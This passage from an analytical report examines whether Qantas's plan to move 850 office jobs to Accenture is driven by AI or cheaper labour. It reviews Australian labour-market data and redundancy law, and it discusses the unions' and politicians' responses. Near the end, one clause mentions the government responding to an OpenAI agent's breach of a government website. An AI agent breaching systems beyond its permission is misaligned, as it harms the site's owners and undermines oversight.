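The Commonwealth Bank had said there was less work to do, but calls were rising. Qantas has said that the work will continue at Accenture, so a Qantas accounts clerk could not win in the same way by showing that invoices keep arriving. Qantas has also given no date for automation that could be proved wrong in 2027.

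Staff in some of the 850 jobs may be in much the same position as the bank's call centre workers. This would be the case if Qantas abolishes a role because it has removed a duplicated task and the remaining staff then work overtime to do that task, or if the handover goes badly and people in Mascot spend their days correcting Accenture's work. To prove either, staff would need records from before the handover of how many invoices they processed, how long these took and how many went wrong. They have until about the middle of next year to collect these records, and it would be sensible to start now.

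Reversing the cuts would cost Qantas far more than it cost the bank, which had to keep 45 people, because Qantas has signed a seven-year contract. Good workload figures are therefore more likely to save some jobs, or delay their removal, than to stop the deal. The bank's settlement is still a useful model for the ASU, because its choice between staying, moving and leaving is very close to the "real choice" that Cowen asked for.

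### The Reserve Bank's assessment

Hudson's explanation would be easier to believe if AI were already eliminating office jobs across Australia. MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026) quotes a speech that Sarah Hunter, an assistant governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), the country's central bank, gave in the week of the Qantas announcement. She said AI had not yet affected headcount at most of the firms the bank regularly talks to, and that they did not expect it to over the next year. She saw "tentative signs of adjustment" in occupations more exposed to AI, where job advertising and employment had been weaker, particularly for the young. But she called the differences modest and said it was too early to tell whether AI had caused them.

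In an RBA staff note of 9 November, *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market*, Major (2026) explains how such an assessment works. Major grouped occupations by a score that estimates how much of their work AI could automate, then compared what happened to them before and after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Major reached much the same conclusion as Hunter, although the views in the note are Major's and not the bank's.

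Major acknowledged that the scores measure what AI could do, not whether any employer uses it. A high score also doesn't imply fewer jobs, because occupations that are easier to automate tend to be those in which AI can help workers most. Major described the exercise as descriptive, not causal.

Overseas research that Major cites found that where AI seems to have affected young workers in exposed occupations, it has done so through weaker hiring rather than more layoffs. One would expect this from gradual automation, since an employer can choose not to replace people who leave. If a tenth of Qantas's remaining affected office staff left each year and were not replaced, about half of the 850 jobs would be vacant after seven years without any redundancies. Qantas needs redundancies on its timetable because it is moving the work, not because software will take over part of it later.

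### What employers report

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) asked businesses about AI and job vacancies for the first time in August 2026. About 82 per cent said AI had made no difference to their vacancies, and 3.8 per cent said it had reduced them, Information Age reported. In professional, scientific and technical services, which include accounting and advertising firms, 5.2 per cent reported a reduction. About 8 per cent of all businesses expected AI to reduce their vacancies in the next 12 months.

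These answers are less reassuring for office workers than they look. They concern vacancies rather than existing jobs, as Xinhua's *Two-thirds of Australian businesses expect no AI impact on job vacancies* (2026) pointed out. The percentages are also shares of businesses, not jobs, so a few very large employers could cut thousands of office jobs without changing them much.

A year earlier, by contrast, just over half of the larger companies in an RBA survey expected AI to reduce their headcount within three years, according to AAP's *The roles expected to be in hot demand from AI boom*. The RBA's *Technology Investment and AI* (2025) describes the survey, which covered more than 100 medium and large firms. The two results are compatible if most of those expecting reductions thought they would come in the second or third year. Hudson's claim that other companies are preparing for AI is therefore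 believable, even though few employers report that AI has led to job losses so far.

### Government research on exposed occupations

In July, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) published more detailed numbers, using the same source of AI exposure scores as Major. Its report, *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6 per cent in the most exposed group and 9.5 per cent in the least exposed. The most exposed group includes accountants, accounting clerks, purchasing clerks and marketing professionals, so it covers a good part of the work Qantas is moving. It also includes software programmers, whose numbers grew by 25 per cent.

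Clerical work was declining long before ChatGPT, so DEWR also built a statistical model to separate a new effect from the old trend, using quarterly figures for 355 occupations from 2015 onwards. For an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI than average (well above average but not extreme), employment in February was about 2 per cent lower than the earlier trend implied. Two per cent of 850 jobs is 17, and although a national average can't predict what one airline will do, the comparison gives a sense of how far Qantas's plan exceeds any visible effect of AI on office work by then.

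Even the 2 per cent is uncertain. DEWR repeated the analysis with two other measures of exposure, one of them based on how people use Anthropic's Claude models, and found no statistically significant effect with either. The effect also lost significance when DEWR left out the pandemic years. But it grew stronger when DEWR allowed employers a year to react to ChatGPT, as one would expect if companies need time to reorganise.

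Gross argues in *Kookaburras in the Coal Mine?* that Australia is a good place to look for AI's effects on jobs, because its workers use AI heavily but it has had little of the AI data-centre boom that complicates American figures. The study used linked government records. According to DEWR's summary, it found that earnings and hiring in occupations exposed to AI were no worse overall, with some signs of lower hiring among young people.

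The timing of these studies somewhat favours Qantas. DEWR's figures stop in February 2026, and AI agents have since become much better at office work. A company signing a seven-year contract in November would sensibly plan for the tools it expects to have rather than the average effect of those available in 2023 and 2024.

The economy has also weakened since February, which will make later figures harder to interpret. Unemployment rose from 4.2 per cent that month to 4.9 per cent by October, according to MacroBusiness' *Labor market cracks, RBA done* (2026). Higher interest rates discourage hiring regardless of AI, and Jose and Chen noted that the RBA had raised rates five times during the year.

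### How often companies' AI explanations hold up

Nobody appears to have published the study that would be most useful for this dispute, one that took every company that blamed AI for job cuts in a given year and checked two years later whether software, a contractor's staff or the remaining employees were doing the work. There is therefore no reliable figure for how often such explanations are true, and claims that most AI layoffs are AI washing, or that few are, are guesses.

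*Generative AI*, from the Banque de France, the French central bank, offers the closest comparison because it looks at individual firms as well as occupations. On average, firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI could do or assist with most of the tasks, but contract terminations had fallen too.

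That is mild evidence against taking AI explanations for large job cuts at face value. But the bank didn't test those explanations directly, because it compared firms by how much AI they said they used, not by the reasons they gave for cutting staff. An average can also include both firms that shrank because of AI and firms that grew because of it.

The Commonwealth Bank case also can't show how often companies are right when they attribute job cuts to AI. It is well known because the bank's explanation turned out to be wrong and a union exposed it. If another company had introduced a voice bot, cut 45 jobs and found that calls had fallen, there would have been little to report.

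### Why national figures cannot explain one company's decision

National data can show at most how common AI-related job cuts are, not whether AI caused the cuts at Qantas. If few Australian employers have cut jobs because of AI, it is reasonable to ask Qantas for better evidence than a general statement about the pace of change, but Qantas could still be one of the few. Its 850 job cuts are also far too few to show up in national figures, as they equal about a quarter of one per cent of the 325,000 vacancies that the ABS counted in August.

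A larger difficulty is that employment figures record a worker's occupation but not why the job ended. When an accounting clerk's job is cut in Sydney, the statistics show one fewer accounting clerk, whether software now pays the suppliers or someone in India does. Both have the same effect on the gap between occupations exposed to AI and those that are not.

AI and offshoring also tend to affect the same jobs. DEWR cites Lambert and Schindler (2026), who found that the decline for young workers in AI-exposed occupations might reflect that many of those jobs can be done from home. A job that can be done from home in Sydney can often be done from an office in India. If enough companies follow Coles and Qantas, employment in AI-exposed occupations will fall further behind, and part of the apparent effect of AI will be due to offshoring.

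## What the law requires Qantas to disclose, and what unions can do

Qantas will have to give a reason to the people it makes redundant, although national statistics do not record why a job ended. Its duties come mainly from the Fair Work Act 2009, Australia's main employment law, and its enterprise agreement with the ASU. A redundancy can be lawful under both whether the cause is AI or cheaper labour, but workers and the union have rights to information and some ways to challenge what Qantas tells them.

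### Who has the right to be consulted

The current agreement, Agreement 13, dates from January 2026. Its predecessor, the Fair Work Commission's *Australian Services Union (Qantas Airways Limited) Agreement 12* (2023), sets out Qantas's duties in detail. Agreement 13 probably keeps most of them, though some details may differ, because new agreements tend to carry such clauses over and the Act requires every agreement to provide for consultation on major change.

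Agreement 12 covered only some head office staff. It covered "airline officers" at levels 1 to 9 wherever they worked, but the two senior professional grades above them only in listed operational areas such as safety, engineering and freight. Finance, procurement and marketing are not on the list, so an accounts clerk in Mascot could have rights under the agreement that a senior accountant in the same office lacks.

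This limit followed a dispute over the same grades. In 2022 the Australian Services Union told members that Qantas was trying to remove one in three workers from the agreement by excluding senior professionals. The number of the 850 jobs that the current agreement covers is not public. Some staff outside the agreement will have similar consultation rights under an industry award, which sets minimum conditions for a type of work, but senior managers may be covered by neither.

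### When consultation starts and what Qantas must reveal

Agreement 12 required Qantas to consult once it had made "a definite decision" to introduce a major change likely to affect employees significantly. Qantas then had to notify the affected staff and the ASU as early as practicable. If the same wording applies now, Qantas had no duty under this clause to tell the union about Project iQ in August unless it had already made such a decision. The wording also gives an employer a reason to keep saying that nothing is decided. Cowen complains that Qantas announces job cuts first and consults later, but the agreement allowed that sequence.

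Qantas has signed a contract, so it can hardly argue that it has made no definite decision. A spokesperson told Jose and Chen that the airline would continue to consult unions.

Before implementing a major change, Qantas had to provide "all relevant information" about it, including its nature and expected effects on employees. Qantas also had to discuss ways to avoid or reduce the harm and promptly consider what staff and the union said. But it could withhold confidential information if disclosure would be against its interests. The contract price, the size of Accenture's team and any automation targets would reveal most about AI's role, and Qantas is likely to call all of them confidential.

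The agreement's redundancy clause was more useful for establishing Qantas's motive. Once Qantas decided to make people redundant, it had to inform them, and the ASU if its members were affected, of "the terminations and the reasons for them", as well as the numbers, job categories and timing. The Act similarly requires employers to notify unions when they decide to dismiss 15 or more people for economic, technological or structural reasons.

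This comes close to the "honest explanation" that the ASU demanded in its statement to Australian Aviation. But Qantas might be able to comply with a few sentences, and the clause does not require it to say how many of the jobs it would have cut without AI. The union could argue that a false reason breaches the duty, though it would have to prove the reason false.

Qantas has to disclose much less to the public. As a listed company, it must tell investors about anything likely to have a material effect on its share price, and it must not mislead them. Those rules do not require it to publish a comparison of AI and lower wages as causes of the cuts.

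### Consultation without a veto

The ASU cannot veto the deal, but it can influence how many people Qantas forces out. Agreement 12 required Qantas to investigate alternatives and consult the union on them before any compulsory redundancy. These included other jobs, job swaps, extended or unpaid leave, part-time work, job sharing and a call for volunteers. A job swap could let a clerk who wants to stay replace a colleague in an unaffected team who would rather take a payment and leave.

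An employee who received a redundancy notice and wanted to keep working also had four working days to ask for a review. Qantas then had two weeks to complete it, and the notice period paused during the review. This protection was modest because Qantas was reviewing its own decision.

In a summary of the 2023 deal, the Australian Services Union told members that Qantas had promised not to make anyone covered by Agreement 12 compulsorily redundant as a direct result of outsourcing their position to another ground-handling company. Accenture is not a ground-handling company, so even if Agreement 13 repeats the promise in the same words, it would not protect someone whose accounts work goes to India.

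### What the Fair Work Commission can order

If the ASU thinks Qantas has not consulted properly, it can raise a dispute, as it threatened to do in February. Under Agreement 12, a dispute went first to the employee's supervisor and then to more senior managers. If it remained unsettled, either side could take it to the Fair Work Commission, which could help the two sides negotiate and, if that failed, impose a decision.

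The agreement also limited the Commission's powers. The Commission could ask people to attend or produce documents but could not compel them, and it could not issue interim or "status quo" orders. Qantas could therefore have refused to hand over its internal costings and kept transferring work while the case continued.

The Act has a separate provision for large redundancies. If an employer fails to notify and consult the union, the Commission can make orders to put the workers and union as nearly as possible in the position they would otherwise have been in. Under this power, it cannot order reinstatement or the withdrawal of redundancy notices, but it can order the employer to disclose confidential information to someone who gives an enforceable undertaking to keep it secret. In principle, the ASU could therefore see figures the public does not, but only if Qantas had first failed to notify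 and consult it.

The union could also sue Qantas in the Federal Court for breaching the agreement. The court can impose penalties and grant injunctions, so it could delay some redundancies until Qantas had consulted properly. It would be much less likely to cancel the Accenture contract over flawed consultation.

A dispute can help a union even without a final ruling. The Commonwealth Bank, for example, reversed its cuts after the union went to the Commission.

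The ASU cannot lawfully strike at Qantas yet. The Act bans industrial action until an agreement's nominal expiry date, which for Agreement 13 is probably in 2028, when its scheduled pay rises end. The union has more freedom to strike at Virgin Australia, where it is still negotiating. *Industrial disputes & news* (Missen, 2026) reports that ASU members there stopped work for two to three hours at four airports on 26 November. Qantas expects its first changes by mid-2027, so many of the affected workers could be gone before the union can lawfully strike there.

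### The redundancy test applied to one accounts clerk

Suppose an accounts clerk has worked in Mascot for 12 years and the agreement covers her. In 2027 Qantas gives her tasks to an Accenture team in India and ends her employment. If she claims unfair dismissal, Qantas can defeat the claim by showing that this was a "genuine redundancy".

The defence can succeed only if Qantas no longer needs anyone to do her job because its operational requirements have changed, and if it met any duty to consult her under the agreement or an award. The defence fails if it would have been reasonable in all the circumstances to redeploy her within Qantas or an associated company, such as Jetstar.

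Qantas can meet the requirement that it no longer need "anyone" to do the clerk's job even if somebody in India is paying the same suppliers. The Commission looks at whether the job still exists in the employer's own enterprise, and has accepted that outsourcing can remove it.

She would have a better chance if Qantas had failed to consult her or had overlooked a suitable vacancy. Even then, the Commission would still have to decide whether the dismissal was harsh, unjust or unreasonable. If it was, the Commission could order Qantas to reinstate her or to pay compensation of up to 26 weeks' pay.

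The result would be much the same if software had taken over her tasks.

| Question | Accenture staff in India do the work | Software does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Does Qantas still need its own employee in the job? | Probably not | Probably not |
| Must Qantas consult her? | Yes | Yes |
| Must it consider her for other jobs? | Yes | Yes, perhaps including checking the software's work |
| Redundancy pay under Agreement 12's formula | 43 weeks | 43 weeks |

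The official notes to the 2008 bill that became the Act give a machine taking over an employee's job as an example of a genuine redundancy. AI fits that example without a new rule. The reason given could still make a practical difference to an employee. A clerk who hears that software is replacing her may ask to be trained to supervise it, while one who hears that her job is moving to India may ask who will supervise the contractor. Neither request creates a right to the new job.

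Her redundancy pay is three weeks' pay for each of her first five years of service and four weeks' pay for each year after that, capped at 95 weeks for most staff. The Act's minimum for someone with her service is only 12 weeks. For many long-serving staff, whether the agreement covers them will probably matter more financially than whether AI caused the cuts.

A senior manager may not be able to bring an unfair dismissal claim. Employees not covered by an award or agreement cannot bring one if they earn more than an indexed threshold, which was A$183,100 in 2025–26.

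The clerk could also benefit if Accenture hired her to do the same work in Australia within three months. The Act's transfer-of-business rules would generally carry her Qantas agreement over to Accenture. According to FairWorkMate, Qantas used these rules when it moved QantasLink staff onto Agreement 13. The rules protect workers' pay, but they also give a contractor a reason to hire someone else.

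### Helensburgh Coal and work done by contractors

In August 2025, Australia's highest court broadened, or at least clarified, the duty to consider other jobs in a case involving the mining company Helensburgh Coal. According to Humphry, of the law firm MDC Legal, the company dismissed 47 permanent employees in 2020 because the pandemic had reduced demand, but kept using contractors for similar work. Dismissed workers argued that the company should have given them some of that work.

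The Commission agreed that it would have been reasonable to redeploy them. The employer appealed as far as the High Court, arguing that the Commission had no right to second-guess its business decisions (Cooper Grace Ward, 2025). All five judges rejected the appeal. The ruling covered 22 workers, according to Graham in *Digging Deeper into Redeployment*.

In *Helensburgh Coal Pty Ltd v Bartley* (2025), the High Court of Australia held that the Fair Work Commission could ask whether an employer might have changed its enterprise to make a position available. An employer therefore cannot just check its list of vacancies. Baker McKenzie (2025) advised employers to consider making roles available as well as filling vacant ones. In *High Court redundancy ruling allows FWC to question if all possible redeployment*, Kennedys interprets the decision as covering roles held by contractors, labour-hire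 staff and other outsourced workers.

Qantas can argue that this does not threaten the Accenture deal, even though Accenture's employees will be doing the work of the people Qantas dismisses. The mine's contractors worked alongside its own employees, and the company could replace one with the other without moving the operation. Accenture's staff in India will work in Accenture's offices and under its managers. Qantas can say that those positions are outside its enterprise, and that bringing the work back would mean undoing a seven-year contract rather than redeploying a clerk.

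The ruling is more likely to help with work that contractors still do in Australia. If Qantas pays an agency for temporary bookkeepers in Mascot during the handover, the clerk could ask why Qantas did not give her that work. She could ask the same about work done by Accenture's Australian team, though the contract might make it harder for Qantas to place anyone there. The Commission would consider her skills, the training she would need and how long the work would last.

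*Helensburgh Coal* therefore gives the ASU a good reason to ask for a list of contractor roles across the Qantas group. It does not automatically entitle redundant staff to those roles or require Qantas to prove that AI made the outsourcing necessary.

### The ground crew case

Qantas has already lost one major outsourcing case, in which the outcome depended on its motive. In August 2020, when the pandemic had grounded most of its aircraft, it proposed outsourcing the baggage handling and other ground work that its own staff still did at ten airports. It confirmed the decision in November. The Transport Workers' Union (TWU) challenged the decision in the Federal Court, and the litigation eventually covered about 1,820 workers.

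Qantas argued that it outsourced its ground crew's work to save money. The crew's agreement was about to reach its nominal expiry date, after which they could bargain for a new one and lawfully strike. In 2021, Justice Michael Lee accepted that Qantas had sound commercial reasons, but found that it had not disproved the allegation that it outsourced the work partly to prevent the crew from doing so.

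Under the Act's general protections, an employer must not dismiss people, or otherwise harm them at work, for certain prohibited reasons, such as to prevent them from exercising a workplace right. If a worker or union alleges such a reason and establishes the other parts of the claim, the court presumes that was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise. A prohibited reason can make the decision unlawful even if the employer also had good commercial reasons.

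Qantas lost its first appeal in 2022. In the High Court it argued that the workers could not yet strike when it made the decision, so they had no existing right for the law to protect. The court unanimously disagreed in September 2023, holding that an employer also breaks the law if it acts to stop workers from using a right they will have later.

The workers won but did not get their jobs back, because Lee had refused to order reinstatement in 2021. He later found that Qantas would have outsourced the work lawfully within about a year anyway, which limited the workers' claims for lost wages. In December 2024 Qantas and the TWU agreed on a A$120 million compensation fund, an average of about A$66,000 per worker.

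In August 2025 Lee added a penalty of A$90 million, about three-quarters of the maximum and the largest an Australian court had imposed for a breach of employment law. He ordered Qantas to pay A$50 million of it to the TWU, which had brought the case when no public regulator did, and left the question of who would receive the rest for a later hearing. The compensation and penalty came to A$210 million, roughly two years of the savings Qantas had expected from the outsourcing.

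Qantas would have defeated the claim if it had proved that it acted only to save money. The case therefore does not make outsourcing unlawful in itself, even when a company replaces its own employees with cheaper workers.

### Whether the ASU could bring a similar claim

AI washing is not one of the prohibited reasons. If Qantas exaggerated AI's role but moved the jobs only because Accenture offered a good price, the ground crew ruling would not make the redundancies unlawful. The ASU would need to allege, for example, that Qantas acted partly to weaken the union or to remove office staff before the next round of bargaining. No public evidence suggests either motive.

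A claim about pay might be easier to connect to the union's existing argument. The general protections also prohibit employers from dismissing workers for being entitled to the benefits of an enterprise agreement. In 2001, under an earlier law, the ASU defended a court victory over the Melbourne council of Greater Dandenong, which had outsourced home care work partly because of its own staff's entitlements. The High Court has since given more weight to evidence of what decision-makers were thinking, so this argument would probably be hard to win against Qantas. Still, because of this protection, Qantas could be slightly safer in court attributing the cuts to AI than to the cost of the ASU agreement.

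The union's one major advantage in such a case would be that Qantas would have to defend its reasons with evidence. Its executives would probably have to testify, and the court could order it to produce internal documents. But after the ground crew penalty, Qantas had a strong reason to record its commercial motives carefully before signing with Accenture. The documents might show that cheaper labour mattered most and still clear Qantas of acting for a prohibited reason.

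### What the ASU has done since the announcement

There appears to be no public account of what the ASU and its Qantas members decided at the meeting arranged for 10 November. As of 5 December 2026, there is no public report that the ASU has lodged a dispute with the Commission over the Accenture deal or started a court case.

The Qantas dispute in Missen's roundup of 2 December is about pay and working conditions, over which TWU members at Qantas Ground Services struck for 24 hours in late October. The ASU may well be negotiating privately. Its dispute procedure starts with meetings inside the company, and an unfair dismissal claim would be premature until Qantas decides who has to leave.

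### The political response

Senator Barbara Pocock, the Greens' spokesperson on employment, criticised Qantas and the Labor government. The Communist Party of Australia's *Greens slam Qantas job cuts* (2026) reprints a statement in which she accused large companies of "hiding behind claims of cost savings" while making large profits. According to the statement, Qantas received A$2.7 billion in public money during the pandemic, partly to keep its workers employed, and its chief executive earned A$6.8 million last year.

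Pocock said Labor was doing nothing to protect workers from "AI-driven job cuts". This is hard to reconcile with her accusation of AI washing, and the unions' position has the same problem.

She also attacked the government for its own use of Accenture, saying the cost of the Bureau of Meteorology's new website had "ballooned" from A$4 million to A$96 million. The smaller figure was the bureau's cost for the redesign alone, so the comparison exaggerates the increase. Accenture's record on large technology projects is still a fair question, because Qantas is relying on its ability to manage them.

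Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more cautious. When reporters asked him about Qantas as he announced the government's response to an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website, he said AI "represents an enormous opportunity and a major economic issue", according to Jose and Chen. A government spokesperson said workers should see the benefits of new technology and employers should invest in training them to use it. Neither is reported to have said whether the government accepted Qantas's explanation, and such training would do little for workers whose jobs are moving to India.

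The ACTU wants the law to give workers a say earlier. In July 2025 it proposed "AI implementation agreements", which employers would have to negotiate with staff before introducing AI. These binding agreements would cover job security, retraining, privacy and openness about how the employer uses AI. Employer groups objected that this could give unions a veto, delay useful technology and hold back productivity. Employers can also point out that they already have to consult on major changes.

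That last objection is weaker than it sounds, because consultation on major change usually starts after the employer has decided. The concern about a veto is more serious. If an employer cannot use AI until the union agrees, the union can hold out for almost anything. Independent arbitration with a short deadline would reduce that risk, though employers would still lose some control over timing.

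The proposal might also have done little for the 850 workers at Qantas. If the duty to negotiate began only when AI was introduced, their work would already have moved to Accenture by then. To help such workers, the law would have to require a company to negotiate when it proposes outsourcing as a step towards automation, before it signs the contract.
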